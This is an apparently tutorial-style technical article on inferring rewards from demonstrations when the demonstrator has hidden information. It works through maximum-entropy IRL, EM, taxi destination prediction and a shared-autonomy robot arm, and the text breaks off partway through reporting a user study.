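# Reward inference when the demonstrator knows more than the observer

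## Learning a reward from behaviour that is only partly visible

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward someone was pursuing from a record of what they did. A reward is a numerical score for being in a situation or taking an action. IRL is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The demonstrator (many papers say "expert") is the person, animal or machine that acts, and the learner watches and infers the reward.

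*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell, who gave an early formal treatment of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a reward from which it can learn to do a task well. Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), following Russell, notes that a small change in the surroundings can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies.

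The standard methods assume that the learner sees everything the demonstrator acted on, but often it doesn't. For example, a driver knows where the trip will end, but the learner has only a GPS trace. A nurse has seen the patient's face, but the learner has only the chart.

### One record, many rewards

The usual model of the demonstrator's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return possible. Inverse reinforcement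 learning (IRL) starts with an MDP whose reward is unknown and looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrator's trajectories.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Less trivial rewards fit too. Potential shaping turns one reward that fits into others by assigning any number $\psi(s)$ to each state and adding $\gamma\psi(s')-\psi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't favour any policy over another.

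More data does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered a demonstrator with a softmax policy, one that picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and supposed that the learner knows this policy exactly. Choose any function $v(s)$ at all. Then, with the noise in the policy scaled to one, the reward

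$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, and $v$ is its value function. They also give a counting argument. With $n$ states and $k$ actions the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to earlier work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces, where two rewards produce the same softmax behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping or on events that never occur. The learner needs additional structure to narrow down the reward further. A restriction on the form of the reward can be enough. Cao and colleagues show that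 demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also be enough.

The question of identification is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. In reward inference it would not, even when the learner sees everything.

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number is a poor way to test it. Arora and Doshi prefer the inverse learning error, $\lVert V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi_E}\rVert$. Here $V^{\pi_E}$ is the value of the demonstrator's policy and $V^{\hat\pi_E}$ is the value of the policy that the learned reward implies, both measured under the true reward. Calculating this error requires knowing the true reward, so it suits simulations but not field data.

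### Matching features and committing to nothing else

Most methods in the cases below restrict the reward to a weighted sum of measured features, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ might be miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and the learner has to find the weights $\theta$. The feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$ are $f(\tau)$, and their average over the demonstrations is $\tilde f$. Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2004 that a policy that reproduces $\tilde f$ earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, because expected reward is $\theta^\top\tilde f$.

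Many distributions over trajectories reproduce $\tilde f$, though, so we need a rule for choosing among them. One early approach looked for weights that make the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that often no such weights exist, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the model captures only part of the relevant state. From the distributions that match the features, they instead chose the one with the highest entropy (the most uncertain one), which makes one path more likely than another only as far as matching the features requires.

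The derivation is short when actions have certain outcomes. Maximize $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)=\tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1$. Give the first constraint the multipliers $\theta$ and the second the multiplier $\mu$, differentiate with respect to $P(\tau)$, and set the result to zero:

$$-\log P(\tau)-1+\theta^\top f(\tau)+\mu=0 .$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

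$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau')\big).$$

A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The multipliers that enforced the matching have turned into the reward weights.

To fit the weights, the learner maximizes the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is $\ell(\theta)=\theta^\top\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. Its gradient is

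$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)f(\tau),$$

observed features minus expected features. Take a walker who can reach the far bank by a bridge or by a longer way through a wood, with a single feature that equals 1 for the bridge. In ten walks she takes the bridge eight times. At $\theta=0$ the model expects 0.5, the gradient is $0.8-0.5=0.3$, and the weight goes up. It stops at $\theta=\log 4\approx1.39$, where the model also gives the bridge a probability of 0.8.

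The function $\ell(\theta)$ is concave, so any local maximum is global and the climb cannot get stuck at a lower peak. Its first term is linear, and the term it subtracts, $\log Z(\theta)$, is convex because its Hessian is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the model, which is positive semidefinite. The maximum may not be unique, though. If some combination of features has the same total on every path, as a shaping term does when all paths share their start and end points, then moving $\theta$ along that combination changes the reward but does not change the probability of any path. With complete data, the rewards that fit best therefore form a single connected flat region rather than separate peaks.

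Ziebart and colleagues call this property "convex", as does *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021). They mean the same thing, since optimizers conventionally minimize and the negative of a concave function is convex.

### When outcomes are random

When actions have uncertain results, a path depends partly on chance. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues accounted for this with an approximation that multiplies each path's weight $\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))$ by the probability of its chance transitions. Snoswell and colleagues later derived the same formula rigorously, showing that among the distributions that match the features, it gives the one closest to what the dynamics alone would produce. The formula still has odd consequences.

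*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the problem using a choice between a safe detour to a goal and a shortcut that is equally likely to reach the goal or a very bad state. Suppose the goal has reward 1, the bad state has reward −100, and there is no discounting. The path weights are $e^{1}$ for the detour, $\tfrac12e^{1}$ for the shortcut that reaches the goal, and practically zero for the one that reaches the bad state. The formula therefore predicts the shortcut a third of the time, although its average reward is −49.5. Making the bad state worse doesn't change this, because the path to it already has almost no weight. A learner fitting this model to someone who always avoids the shortcut would have to infer that they like the detour itself.

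The formula goes wrong by treating the agent as if it could choose lucky outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the error to how value is passed back from the next state. The formula uses $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp V(s')]$, which the best outcome dominates, when it should use the average $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Plain entropy also counts randomness in the environment as randomness in the agent's choices, so it gives the agent what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy" for entering unpredictable states.

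The repair came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Causal entropy,

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}),$$

measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. Future states, which the agent could not have known, drop out. Maximizing this quantity under the same feature constraints gives a policy that the learner can compute backwards from the last step:

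$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$
$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(s,a),\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)\big).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the value of an action and $V_t$ the value of a state, with $V$ equal to zero after the last step. This is the soft Bellman recursion. The ordinary Bellman recursion, the standard way to compute an optimal policy, takes the maximum over actions where this one takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The last equation is the softmax policy: two actions worth 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. In the shortcut example the gamble now has its true average value of −49.5, and its predicted probability is about $10^{-22}$. (Economists arrive at the same softmax rule by a different road, from private shocks to the payoff of each option.)

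The gradient is still observed minus expected features. Gleave and Toyer show that the log-likelihood reduces to the demonstrator's average return under $r_\theta$ minus the soft value of the starting state, plus a constant. With a linear reward, the soft value is convex in $\theta$, so the log-likelihood is again concave. The reduction assumes that transitions in the data occur with the MDP's probabilities, which is only roughly true of a finite sample. When transitions are deterministic, the 2008 and 2010 methods coincide. The causal version is still used. For instance, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations.

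### Filling in what the learner cannot see

All of this requires $\tilde f$, which the learner can compute only by seeing whole trajectories with every relevant feature. The softmax policy allows for actions that the reward doesn't explain, which Gleave and Toyer describe as random mistakes. But an action that looks random to the learner may have been largely determined by something the demonstrator knew.

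Call that something $z$, the hidden variable, and call the visible part of the record $y$. The learner cannot evaluate $P(y,z\mid\theta)$ without $z$. It can add up the possibilities:

$$P(y\mid\theta)=\sum_z P(y,z\mid\theta).$$

The marginal likelihood of the visible behaviour sums over the possible hidden parts of the trajectory. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) writes out this likelihood for trajectories with missing stretches. It argues against fitting only the visible parts, since the missing stretches may contain the actions that reveal the reward. The logarithm of the sum need not be concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, so it can have separate peaks.

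Expectation-maximization (EM) is the usual way of climbing such a function. It starts from a guess $\theta_0$ and alternates two steps.

- **E-step.** With the current weights, compute how probable each value of the hidden variable is given what the learner saw, $q(z)=P(z\mid y,\theta_k)$.
- **M-step.** Treat the data as complete, weighting each possible completion by $q(z)$, and choose $\theta_{k+1}$ to maximize $\sum_z q(z)\log P(y,z\mid\theta)$.

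In maximum-entropy IRL, the M-step is the concave problem from the previous pages, with filled-in feature averages in place of observed ones. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) credits Wang and colleagues with first combining EM and the maximum-entropy principle in this way, in 2001. The exact procedure never lowers the marginal likelihood between rounds, but it can still converge to a local maximum that is not the global one. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes a common precaution, which is to restart from random weights and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

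Suppose the learner misses two of the walker's ten walks and, in the other eight, sees her take the bridge six times and go through the wood twice. If the current model gives the bridge probability $p$, EM's E-step counts the missing walks as $2p$ bridge crossings, and the M-step sets the new $p$ to $(6+2p)/10$. Starting from 0.5, the estimate goes to 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, and converges to 0.75, which is the bridge's share of the eight visible walks. Filling in the missing walks added nothing because the learner had no evidence about which route she took on those two. EM helps when the visible part constrains the hidden part, for example when someone saw the walker on the far bank at noon, too early for her to have come through the wood.

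### Goals, movements and knowledge

What $z$ stands for varies a good deal, and the difference matters more than the shared formula suggests.

The hidden variable $z$ can be the demonstrator's goal, such as a taxi driver's unknown destination, in which case $z$ selects the reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) generalises this to a demonstrator with a set of possible intentions, each with its own reward $r_z$, who can switch intention at any step. It fits the rewards using an EM procedure with an IRL solver inside it.

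The hidden information $z$ can be part of the demonstrator's trajectory, such as a stretch of a patrol route behind a wall (the robotics papers call this occlusion), or how hard a hand gripped when the camera recorded only where it moved. This leaves $\tilde f$ without whatever the hidden part would have contributed. Physical constraints often help the observer infer that part. For example, a patroller who leaves one end of a corridor and turns up at the other must have crossed the middle.

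The missing information can also be what the demonstrator saw or knew. The reward may then be the same on every occasion and the recorded movements complete, while the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ depends on something outside the record, $z$. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this situation, which can arise in hospital records. No law of motion links a person's knowledge to their visible path, so the learner has much less evidence from which to infer what is missing, and the fitted reward tends to account for the effects of that knowledge instead. For example, a walker who has heard that a bridge is closed takes a detour through a wood, and a learner who doesn't know about the closure concludes that she likes trees. Her detour is information-driven behaviour, meaning that it is explained by what she knew rather than by a difference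 in reward, and the learner's conclusion is a misattribution. A log of bridge closures would correct it, but more walks of the same kind might not.

These cases can overlap. For example, a destination that a passenger has just named is both a goal and a piece of knowledge. The important distinction is whether $z$ enters the model in the reward, in the trajectory, or in the information behind the policy.

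In all three, the demonstrator has something that the learner lacks. Other work studies demonstrators who cannot see the state themselves. It uses the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only clues about the state and acts on a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Arora and Doshi distinguish Choi and Kim's POMDP method, in which the demonstrator's own perception is imperfect, from the occlusion methods, in which the demonstrator knows its state and only the learner's view is poor. Choi and Kim's learner receives either the demonstrator's policy or its starting belief together with its observations and actions, so it can reconstruct what the demonstrator believed at each moment.

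Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey simulated such a case in their 2010 paper. A mechanic faces a car that will not start and can either test a component, which reveals its status, or repair it. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement, and the learner has to infer how the mechanic weighs them. Neither the mechanic nor the learner sees directly which part has failed, but both see the test results. The learner can therefore average over the possible faults, as the mechanic must, and maximize the entropy of the actions given the observations without knowing the true state. The resulting model predicted the mechanic's next action better than one based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. If the learner could not see the test results, the mechanic would again have private knowledge, and the learner could mistake a repair prompted by a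 failed test for one made for profit.

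## Taxi drivers whose destination is unknown

A taxi driver's destination is a very simple hidden variable. It is one place on a map, it usually stays the same for the whole trip, and an observer learns it when the cab stops. Ziebart and colleagues developed their 2008 method to learn which routes drivers prefer, and then to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

The data are GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks at all times of day and covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers knew the city well. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same data, reports that all of them had lived in the area for at least 15 years and that they had driven taxis for about 13 years on average.

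### One set of weights for every trip

In the model, the states are the road network's roughly 300,000 segments, and the actions are about 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next. Outcomes are certain, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Every segment has a negative reward. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and no further reward is added or subtracted. Trips with different destinations therefore belong to slightly different MDPs, which differ only in which state is absorbing.

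A path has 22 features. They count the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights on these features do not depend on the destination. A driver bound for the airport and one bound for a hospital trade motorway miles against left turns in the same way, so every trip is evidence about the same 22 weights. For a trip from $A$ to destination $g$, the path distribution is

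$$P(\tau\mid A,g,\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)}{Z(A\to g)},\qquad Z(A\to g)=\sum_{\tau':A\to g}\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau')\big).$$

This is the maximum-entropy distribution from before, with the sum in the denominator restricted to paths that end at $g$.

The obvious alternative is to count what drivers did at each intersection on their way to each destination. Ziebart and colleagues tried this in the companion paper, dividing the map into a grid of destination cells. With a single cell, which ignores the destination, counting predicted 85.8% of turns correctly. With four million cells, it predicted only 59.3%, because hardly any earlier trips to the same cell had passed through the same intersection. The reward model used the exact destination and predicted 91.0%.

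The sum $Z(A\to g)$ can be infinite, because it includes paths that drive in circles before arriving. Suppose every intersection has three exits and every segment costs $c$. There are roughly $3^n$ paths of $n$ segments, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so the sum is finite only if $c$ exceeds $\log 3\approx1.1$. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their weights over a smaller, fixed class of reasonably good paths, which limited the circling and saved a lot of computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later proved that, for a linear reward, the weights that keep the full sum finite form a convex set, so restricting the weights to that set does not create separate peaks.

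### Predicting the route

Ziebart and colleagues matched the GPS points to roads and cut the traces into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the remainder, fewer than 2,000 trips, and tested on the other 7,403. Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route between them.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the real path |
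|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Learning the weights by any of these methods beat assuming that drivers take the fastest road. That assumption is poor for ordinary drivers too. The companion paper cites an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The maximum-entropy model matched about one percentage point more of the distance than its closest rival, which is a small but statistically significant gain. Its advantage in log-probability is more impressive. If these are natural logarithms, a gap of 1.06 means that the model typically gave the real path nearly three times the probability. The log-probability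 column matters most for what follows, because inferring a destination depends on the probabilities of paths.

The action-based model picks each turn with probability proportional to the exponential of the value of the *best* route after that turn. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate a flaw in this model with three equally good routes from $A$ to $B$. One leaves at the first fork, while the other two share a road and split later. At the first fork, the model compares only the best route on each side, finds them equal, and gives the lone route 50% and the other two 25% each. The probabilities are different on the way back from $B$ to $A$. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions. If drivers used all three routes equally, a learner fitting the action-based model would have to infer that they disliked the lone route.

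Even the best model missed by more than a tenth of the distance on almost half of the trips, partly because one set of weights had to serve 25 drivers with different tastes. Another reason is that a driver may be acting on information that the learner cannot observe. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues list this among the sources of uncertainty in observed behaviour.

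### Inferring the destination from part of a trip

Now suppose the cab is still moving. The learner has observed its path $\zeta$ from $A$ to its current position $B$ and must estimate the probability of each possible destination.

If the destination is $g$, the complete trip consists of $\zeta$ followed by some path $\eta$ from $B$ to $g$. The learner doesn't know $\eta$, so it adds up all the possibilities:

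$$P(\zeta\mid g)=\frac{\sum_{\eta:B\to g}\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\zeta)+\theta^\top f(\eta)\big)}{Z(A\to g)}=\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\zeta)\big)\,\frac{Z(B\to g)}{Z(A\to g)}.$$

Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior $P(g)$ and divides by the total over all destinations. The factor $\exp(\theta^\top f(\zeta))$, which holds the cost of the stretch already driven, is the same for every destination, so it appears in every term above and below the line and cancels. Writing $V_g(x)=\log Z(x\to g)$ for the soft value of being at $x$ on the way to $g$, what remains is

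$$P(g\mid\zeta)\propto P(g)\,\frac{Z(B\to g)}{Z(A\to g)}=P(g)\exp\big(V_g(B)-V_g(A)\big).$$

The exponent measures how much closer the driver has come to $g$, with distance measured by the expected difficulty of the drive rather than in miles. Probability therefore shifts towards the destinations she has approached and away from the others.

A driver has two possible destinations, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. At the start, the soft value is −10 for both. At the current point, it is −8 for destination 1 and −11 for destination 2, so the driver is 2 units closer to the first and 1 unit further from the second. The weights are $0.2\,e^{2}\approx1.48$ and $0.8\,e^{-1}\approx0.29$, and the posterior probability of destination 1 is $1.48/1.77$, or about 83%. If the stretch so far had a reward of −3, both weights would shrink by a factor of $e^{-3}$ and the posterior would still be 83%.

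Because the factor for the stretch already driven cancels, the posterior depends only on the start and the current position. A driver who zigzagged to $B$ therefore gets the same posterior as one who drove there directly from the same start. This follows from the assumption of shared weights. If people going to the airport cared more about time than other people did, the stretch already driven would have a different reward for them, the factor would not cancel, and the route would be evidence about the destination.

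Ziebart and colleagues tested the formula on trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh, with a prior taken from the training trips. In their example, a cab has driven west on a road that would be a poor route to any of the three eastern destinations. The formula gives nearly all the probability to the two western ones, and the split between them depends mostly on the prior.

The companion paper has a harder test with 1,881 trips and no short list of destinations. The model's prediction was the average of the possible locations, weighted by their probabilities. Its average error was 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip, 4.7 km after 60% and 3.3 km after 90%. Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers make efficient progress in travel time, had clearly larger errors early on (7.7 km at best after a tenth of the trip) and slightly smaller ones around the 60% mark. Cabs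 are hard to predict because they visit many more places than ordinary cars do. Picking the single most probable destination after a tenth of the trip gave an average error of 11.2 km, so committing early to one guess made the predictions much worse. This also matters for a robot that has to start helping before its user's goal is clear.

### Why a hidden destination did not spoil the learning

The destination was unknown only at prediction time. Every training trip was complete, so its last point showed the destination. The log-likelihood of a complete trip, $\theta^\top f(\tau)-\log Z(A\to g)$, is therefore concave as before, and so is the sum over trips with different destinations. Fitting the weights did not require EM, which the paper mentions only in a footnote about random outcomes.

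Suppose instead that the recordings had stopped before the cabs arrived. The log-likelihood of a partial trip would be

$$\log P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\theta^\top f(\zeta)+\log\sum_g P(g)\exp\big(V_g(B)-V_g(A)\big).$$

Each $V_g$ is convex in $\theta$, but the difference between two convex functions can curve either way, so there can be separate peaks. Telling the learner the destination would remove the sum over $g$ but leave the difference. Watching the trip to its end restores concavity, because then $B=g$ and $V_g(B)=0$.

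In *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, Gaurav and Ziebart (2019) deliberately gave up a concave objective. They argued that the weights that make whole paths most probable need not be the best for predicting goals, especially when data are scarce. The goals were still known in training, but they chose the weights to make the true goal probable given only part of the path. On a task in which people reached for objects, the new model assigned the true goal as much probability on average halfway through the movement as the older training did after 70% of it. Because the new objective can have several local maxima, they suggest starting the search from the weights that the older training finds, which guarantees a result at least as good by the new measure.

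In Pittsburgh, even the "known" destinations were partly guesses. The GPS devices did not record when a passenger got out, so Ziebart and colleagues ended a trip whenever the cab had barely moved for a set time. They point out that a quick drop-off looks much like a long red light. Mistaking a red light for a destination probably does little harm, since the first part of a sensible trip is usually a sensible route to wherever that part ends. Missing a drop-off is worse because it joins two trips into one, so the first passenger's destination looks like a detour on the way to the second's. Dropping circular trips would have removed some of these joined trips, but not all.

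### A driver who knows that a road is closed

A destination is a convenient hidden variable because it enters the model in one place and the learner can observe it when the trip ends. A road closure that the driver knows about but the learner doesn't is less convenient, since it may never appear in the record.

In the example with two destinations, the driver might in fact be going to destination 2. She knows that the direct road is closed, and her detour happens to lead towards destination 1. The learner's map shows the road as open, so the learner calculates as before and gives destination 1 a probability of 83%. With the closure on the map, the soft value of destination 2 from the start might be −13 instead of −10, because the best route is gone. From the current point it would still be about −11, assuming that the route from there never used the closed road. The driver has then come 2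 units closer to both destinations, so her detour favours neither, and the probability of destination 1 falls back to its prior of 20%.

The learner could treat the closure as a second hidden variable and sum over it. If it gives the road a 5% chance of being closed on any day, the weight for destination 2 becomes $0.8\,(0.95\,e^{-1}+0.05\,e^{2})\approx0.58$, and the probability of destination 1 drops from 83% to 72%. The probability that the road is closed rises from 5% to 18%. This helps only with closures that the model's designer anticipated.

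In training, the same missing information distorts the learned reward. Suppose that drivers choose between a main road and a back street, and take the main road nine times out of ten when it is open. This corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 9\approx2.2$. If roadworks close the main road on 30% of days and the data do not record the closures, the main road's share of trips falls to 63%, and the learner fits a difference of $\log(0.63/0.37)\approx0.53$. If the road is closed on half of the days, its share is 45% and the fitted difference is −0.2. The fitted reward then wrongly favours the back street, which is a misattribution of the kind described earlier.

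The learner cannot detect this error from the fit. The objective is still concave, the optimizer finds the best weight, and the model reproduces the observed share exactly. Because each weight applies to a type of road, some of the error spreads to main roads all over the city.

The taxi drivers rated influences on their route choices from 1 to 5, putting accidents first (4.50) and construction second (4.42), ahead of time of day, sporting events and weather. Ziebart and colleagues then added accidents, congestion and closures to their model from a Yahoo traffic feed collected every 15 minutes, along with the time of day and the day of the week. The share of turns predicted correctly rose from 91.0% to 93.2%, which eliminated about a quarter of the model's errors. The experiment does not separate the effect of closures from that of rush hour, so it is unclear how much closures alone contributed.

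A reward model handles a road closure well once someone has recorded it. Raising the cost of the closed segment and recalculating the paths changes the predicted turns across the whole network, whereas a model that counts turns would need new counts for every closure. To account for unrecorded influences, Ziebart and colleagues gave each road segment its own cost in addition to the costs of its features. The model can then fit a road that drivers avoid for unknown reasons, but it still represents the avoidance as a cost.

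### Larger maps

Snoswell and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal, which gave 19,359 usable paths on a network of 292,604 segments. They had found that the training algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the expected features, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. On the Porto data, their exact version matched more of the distance than a model that always takes the shortest path, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest-path model. This does not necessarily undermine the Pittsburgh results, because Ziebart and colleagues had restricted the possible paths to reasonable ones.

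*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a much larger model, which covers the world's road network with 200 million states and was trained on 110 million trips. In their 2026 survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of IRL that they know of. The model keeps the 2008 design, with an absorbing destination and a reward that all destinations share. Sharing the reward is close to a necessity at this size, because a table of rewards needs one number for each state and action, while a table of policies would need that many for every destination. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so the learner again did not have to infer the destination in training.

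The Google team counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Their model did this for 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The relative improvement was 24% for mopeds and scooters, which they tested in a smaller set of cities.

Most of the gain over the hand-tuned model came from giving each road segment its own reward. In the test cities, the hand-tuned model got 42.7% of car trips right. Maximum-entropy IRL got 45.2% with a linear reward on general road features and 49.2% with a separate reward for every segment. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them tied to particular road segments.

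The team looked at where these individual rewards were largest and found places where the drivers knew something the map did not show. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers went through it. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which offset the penalty for private property. In Spokane, the map marked a stretch as drivable although flexible posts block it, and the model learned a large negative reward there.

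The reward learned in Nottingham wrongly implies that drivers like going through a gate. It still works for finding routes, because the gate is open every day and a permanent bonus has the same effect as correcting the map. Syracuse is harder because the model made a similar correction for a segment that is occasionally closed, and no fixed reward can be right both on days when drivers can use the segment and on days when they can't. The model also used typical travel times instead of live traffic, so when a driver left the usual route to avoid that day's jam, it could only attribute the detour to a preference for the other road.

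## A robot arm helping a user whose target is unknown

Some people with disabilities steer a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick usually controls two directions of movement at a time, and the arm has six or more, so picking up a cup takes many small corrections. In shared autonomy, the robot adds its own movement to the user's. To do this well, it has to infer which object the user wants, because the user doesn't name it. The hidden variable is a goal, as it was for the taxi drivers. A learner that watches taxis only makes predictions, but the robot has to act on its estimate, and its actions affect what it observes next.

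In the usual design, the robot predicts the user's most likely goal and mixes the user's command with a movement towards that goal, giving its own movement more weight as the prediction becomes more certain. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) calls this predict-then-blend and proposes instead that the robot help with all the possible goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities.

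### Inferring the target from the joystick

For each goal $g$, the robot has a maximum-entropy model of how someone who wanted $g$ would move the joystick. The model uses costs instead of rewards. $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost of giving input $u$ when the hand is at $x$ and then continuing to $g$, and $V_g(x)$ is the cost of the best way to $g$ from $x$. After an approximation that makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second, the probability of an input is

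$$\pi(u\mid x,g)=\exp\big(V_g(x)-Q_g(x,u)\big).$$

The exponent is zero for an input that takes the best route to $g$, and otherwise it is minus the cost that the input wastes. Javdani and colleagues set the costs by hand instead of learning them. Each moment spent far from the object costs the same amount, so the cost of reaching it is roughly proportional to its distance. The robot then multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of every input so far:

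$$p(g\mid u_{1:t})\propto p(g)\prod_{i\le t}\pi(u_i\mid x_i,g).$$

Suppose two cups stand 8 units ahead of the hand, one 6 units to the left and one 6 units to the right, so each is 10 units away. The user pushes the hand one unit straight towards the left cup. This wastes no distance if she wants the left cup, but if she wants the right one, it leaves 9.77 units to go instead of 9, wasting 0.77. The probability that she wants the left cup rises from 50% to $1/(1+e^{-0.77})$, or 68%.

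The taxi formula, which needed only the start and the current position, would go wrong here because the robot moves the hand too. If the robot drifts left because the left cup is slightly more probable, a formula based on position would count the drift as evidence for the left cup, and the robot would become more and more confident in its own guess. Javdani and colleagues therefore use only the user's inputs as evidence.

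### Helping before the target is clear

The robot's problem is a POMDP in which the position of the hand is visible and the goal is not. Finding the best action exactly is intractable, so Javdani and colleagues use hindsight optimization, which works out the cost of an action for each goal separately and takes the average:

$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u).$$

Here $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, $a$ is the robot's action, and $Q_g$ is now the cost of taking $a$ followed by the best continuation for $g$. The best continuation differs from goal to goal, so the formula assumes the robot will know the goal from the next step on. The table applies the formula to the two cups, showing the distance left after a one-unit move.

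| Robot's move | To left cup | To right cup | Average at 50% left | Average at 90% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.22 |
| Towards left cup | 9.00 | 9.77 | 9.38 | 9.08 |
| Straight back | 10.82 | 10.82 | 10.82 | 10.82 |

When the cups are equally likely, moving straight ahead is best because it helps with both. A predict-then-blend robot would still be waiting for one cup to become clearly more likely. When the left cup is 90% likely, moving towards it is better.

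The approximation leaves out the value of acting to learn the goal. If backing the hand away would let the user's next push reveal which cup she wants, an exact solution would count that as a benefit. Hindsight optimization gives it no value because the formula assumes that the robot will learn the goal anyway, so the averaged cost is a lower bound on the true one. The omission probably does little harm here. The user keeps giving inputs, so the robot gets information without seeking it, and Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

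### Faster, but not always preferred

Javdani and colleagues tested the method with ten people who had experience in robotics. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table, and each person used two joysticks to pick up each object once with the new method and once with predict-then-blend. Half used the new method first. The participants were faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

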